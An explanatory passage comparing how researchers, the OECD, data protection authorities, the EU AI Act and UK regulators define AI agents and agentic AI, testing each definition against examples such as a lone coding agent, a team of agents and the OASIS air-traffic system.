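The biggest difference is in social ability. Wooldridge and Jennings required it of every agent, whereas the OECD requires it only of the group. A coding agent that never deals with another agent can therefore count as an AI agent under the OECD's definition. The OECD also requires less initiative, since an agent need only pursue a goal that somebody else has set.

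The thermostat is again a difficult case because it senses and acts, has a specific goal and needs no tools. According to PPC Land, the OECD separates autonomy (acting without direct human involvement) from agency (which includes forming goals independently and reasoning about the long term), and gives the thermostat as an example of something that can operate independently but can't reason about goals. The thermostat therefore lacks agency, but the definition of an AI agent mentions only autonomy. A clearer reason to exclude the thermostat is that an AI agent is presumably an AI system, and a thermostat with a fixed rule arguably doesn't infer anything. The coding agent counts as an AI agent, although it gets its goal from a programmer and so has little agency in the OECD's sense.

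Agentic AI, as the OECD describes it, is a kind of multi-agent system. "Multi-agent system" is the older and broader term, covering any agents that share an environment and interact. Two companies' diary agents negotiating a meeting time form a multi-agent system, but not clearly an agentic AI system, because they aren't pursuing a common objective. Steels's rock collectors do have a common objective, but they all follow the same rules and never divide a task into parts.

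OASIS, the air-traffic system, comes much closer to meeting the OECD's definition, because its specialised agents together managed a continuous stream of landings. The main doubt is about supervision, because it sent its instructions to human flow controllers. The OECD's wording doesn't require a language model, so a system built today with the same design but no controllers would seem to qualify.

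The OECD calls a team agentic because it contains several agents, but Amit Chopra of Lancaster University thinks the same team may amount to only one agent. A slide in Chopra's *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* describes agentic AI as "conceptually single agent", because it relies on orchestration, and contrasts it with an approach based on interactions between different kinds of agents. La Malfa and colleagues made a similar complaint about systems in which a developer's script co-ordinates the agents.

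### Botti's objection

Vicent Botti, a multi-agent systems researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de València, thinks the new vocabulary is mostly unnecessary. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025), he argues that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for what researchers already called intelligent agents, and that "multiagentic AI" is another name for multi-agent systems. The word "agentic" came from the social sciences, where the psychologist Albert Bandura popularised it in a 1986 book to describe people who act intentionally and control their own lives.

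Botti's *Agentic AI y Multiagentic*, a 2026 extension in Spanish, distinguishes three levels for describing an agent. The conceptual level covers the properties that make something an agent, the architectural level covers its internal structure, and the technological level covers the techniques used to build it. Botti says that language models mainly change the technological level. They give developers a new way to get from percepts to actions, but the agent still perceives, decides and acts. He calls "agentic agents" a tautology.

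This is convincing about the concept of an agent. Wooldridge's formal model from 1999 fits a coding agent unchanged. But language models also affect the architecture, since a basic coding agent lacks the separate stores for beliefs and intentions found in the Procedural Reasoning System.

Botti worries that people who don't recognise the old problem under its new name will solve it again from scratch. For example, a shopper's agent and a shop's agent may have to agree on a price. For decades, researchers on multi-agent systems have studied negotiation, auctions and ways for agents to judge one another's reputation, and an organisation called FIPA began issuing standards for agent communication in 1996. Some of this work matters less now, because two language models can understand each other without agreeing on a formal vocabulary, but the shopper's agent still needs a way to judge whether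 to trust the shop.

The established terms that Botti wants people to use were less settled than he suggests. He credits Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey with a definition based on "flexible" autonomous action, but that wording comes from their later work. In 1995 they listed four properties instead. Over the next few years, they and their colleagues published several definitions, only some of which count a thermostat as an agent. Going back to the old vocabulary would therefore bring back these disagreements.

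### Describing usage or correcting it

The OECD can reply that it didn't invent "agentic AI" and is only reporting how people use the term. It calls the paper "a descriptive overview" in its blog post, and its definition of agentic AI includes the word "generally". NICT, the Japanese research institute involved in the follow-up work, still says on its *Agentic AI Project* page that there is no unified definition. The OECD also didn't ignore earlier research on agents, since PPC Land lists Stuart Russell among the paper's contributors.

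But the reply only partly works. PPC Land reports that the OECD begins its paper by noting that the industry uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" interchangeably. Bent had noticed the same thing about "agent" and "agentic" in 2025, and expected it to cause trouble for policymakers. The OECD nevertheless concludes that the two terms are "not interchangeable", and says that it wants to help establish more precise and consistent terminology. This goes beyond describing usage to recommending it, so Botti can reasonably ask why the OECD doesn't recommend "multi-agent system".

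Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, explains that the older sense of "AI agent" covers robot vacuum cleaners and video-game characters that follow decision trees. By contrast, *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, a 2025 taxonomy by Ranjan Sapkota and co-authors, treats agentic AI as something new that relies on foundation models (large models such as those behind chatbots), deep learning and reinforcement learning. According to the taxonomy, agentic AI enables agents to analyse the context they are working in, learn continuously and show new levels of autonomy.

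A new name can be useful even if the underlying concept is old. A data protection authority, for example, may need a word for agents that read private documents and can send emails, because other agents, such as robot vacuum cleaners, raise few of the same problems. However, continuous learning is a poor criterion because it would exclude many of the systems that people now call agentic. A basic coding agent's model, for instance, learns nothing permanent from its work.

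The label "agentic AI" also combines having multiple agents with using a language model, although a system can have one without the other. OASIS had dozens of agents but no language model, whereas a coding agent can use a language model and work alone. The French digital science research institute Inria (2026) compared several definitions of agentic AI and found that they all emphasise collaboration between agents as well as autonomy. Darous concludes that institutions generally mean a multi-agent system run by foundation models, which requires both features, though in practice many definitions specify only one.

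### What official definitions cover

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, March 2026) compared eleven official and academic frameworks with technical documents from six AI companies and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Public bodies do offer descriptions, but the same system can count as agentic under one and not under another. The table applies three of them: one from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, one from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and one from Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

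| System | EDPS: co-ordinates multiple agents | ICO: a language or foundation model integrated with tools | Singapore: plans over multiple steps using AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent working alone | No, only an AI agent | Yes | Probably |
| Team of coding agents with an orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OASIS | Yes, on the wording alone | No | Probably |
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | No |

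Definitions of a single AI agent vary just as much. Darous quotes the Spanish data protection authority, which defines one as "an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives". This includes the email labeller but excludes every agent built before language models. The ICO's definition covers any software or system that can carry out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy, so it would include the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser's definition was meant to exclude.

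Osmond and Jego call the EDPS's distinction technically inaccurate because Anthropic and Google Cloud don't require several agents before they call a system agentic. That criticism seems too strong, since the EDPS can use a different label for the same facts. Their better argument is that a company could avoid a rule that applied only to "agentic AI" in the EDPS's sense by giving all the work to one powerful agent. The EDPS's description isn't binding, so for now this argument is a warning to people drafting future rules.

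The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by not defining agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this as deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition that wouldn't need updating whenever the technology changed. The Act regulates AI systems, which it defines much as the OECD does, so it covers both the lone coding agent and the team, along with many systems that nobody would call agents.

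The Act says that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego object that an agent's autonomy isn't a matter of degree, because it comes from putting a model in a loop with tools, and a system either has such a loop or doesn't. The OECD, however, describes four levels of autonomy in action. For a coding agent they might look like this:

- No-action: the agent recommends an edit, and the programmer decides whether to make it.
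- Low: the agent makes the edit only if the programmer approves.
- Medium: the agent makes the edit unless the programmer stops it.
- High: the agent makes the edit without involving anyone.

The same loop can run at all four levels, so whether a system has a loop and how closely people supervise it are separate questions. A regulator may need to ask both.

Osmond and Jego are more persuasive about who is responsible. Suppose one company publishes a language model, and another turns this text generator into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it access to a live database. The Act assigns duties to the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it, but Osmond and Jego say it offers no clear way to divide liability between two companies that have both helped build the agent.

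They also criticise the G7 countries for focusing on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". In their view, an older, smaller model that can change a database in a loop has a lot of agency, unlike a very large model that only writes text, which has none. But the G7 was choosing which models need the most scrutiny, and an advanced model may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to agency.

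Their own proposal, which draws on the companies' documents, has gaps too. It says an agentic system must need minimal human intervention once it has its objectives, which may exclude a coding agent that asks for approval before each edit. The system must also operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Taken literally, this means that an agent that broke its instructions would no longer be agentic AI, even though regulators most want to cover that kind of agent.

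Definitions also affect statistics. PPC Land reports that about half the respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used AI agents or planned to. The survey defined agents as autonomous software that needs little or no direct human intervention. The figure would probably have been higher under the Spanish definition, which would have included people who use AI only to complete lines of code.

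### Rules based on what an agent does

UK regulators have since adopted another term, "personal AI agents". The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published a joint statement in October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). It covers how existing laws apply to these agents. In November, the DRCF members wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that sell the agents.

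A week later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. In *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, Albu (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms have to work out which of these activities require authorisation. Some products may need it from the start, and others only after they change. For example, an assistant that only explains how savings accounts work could come under the rules after an update lets it move a customer's money, whether it consists of one agent or several.
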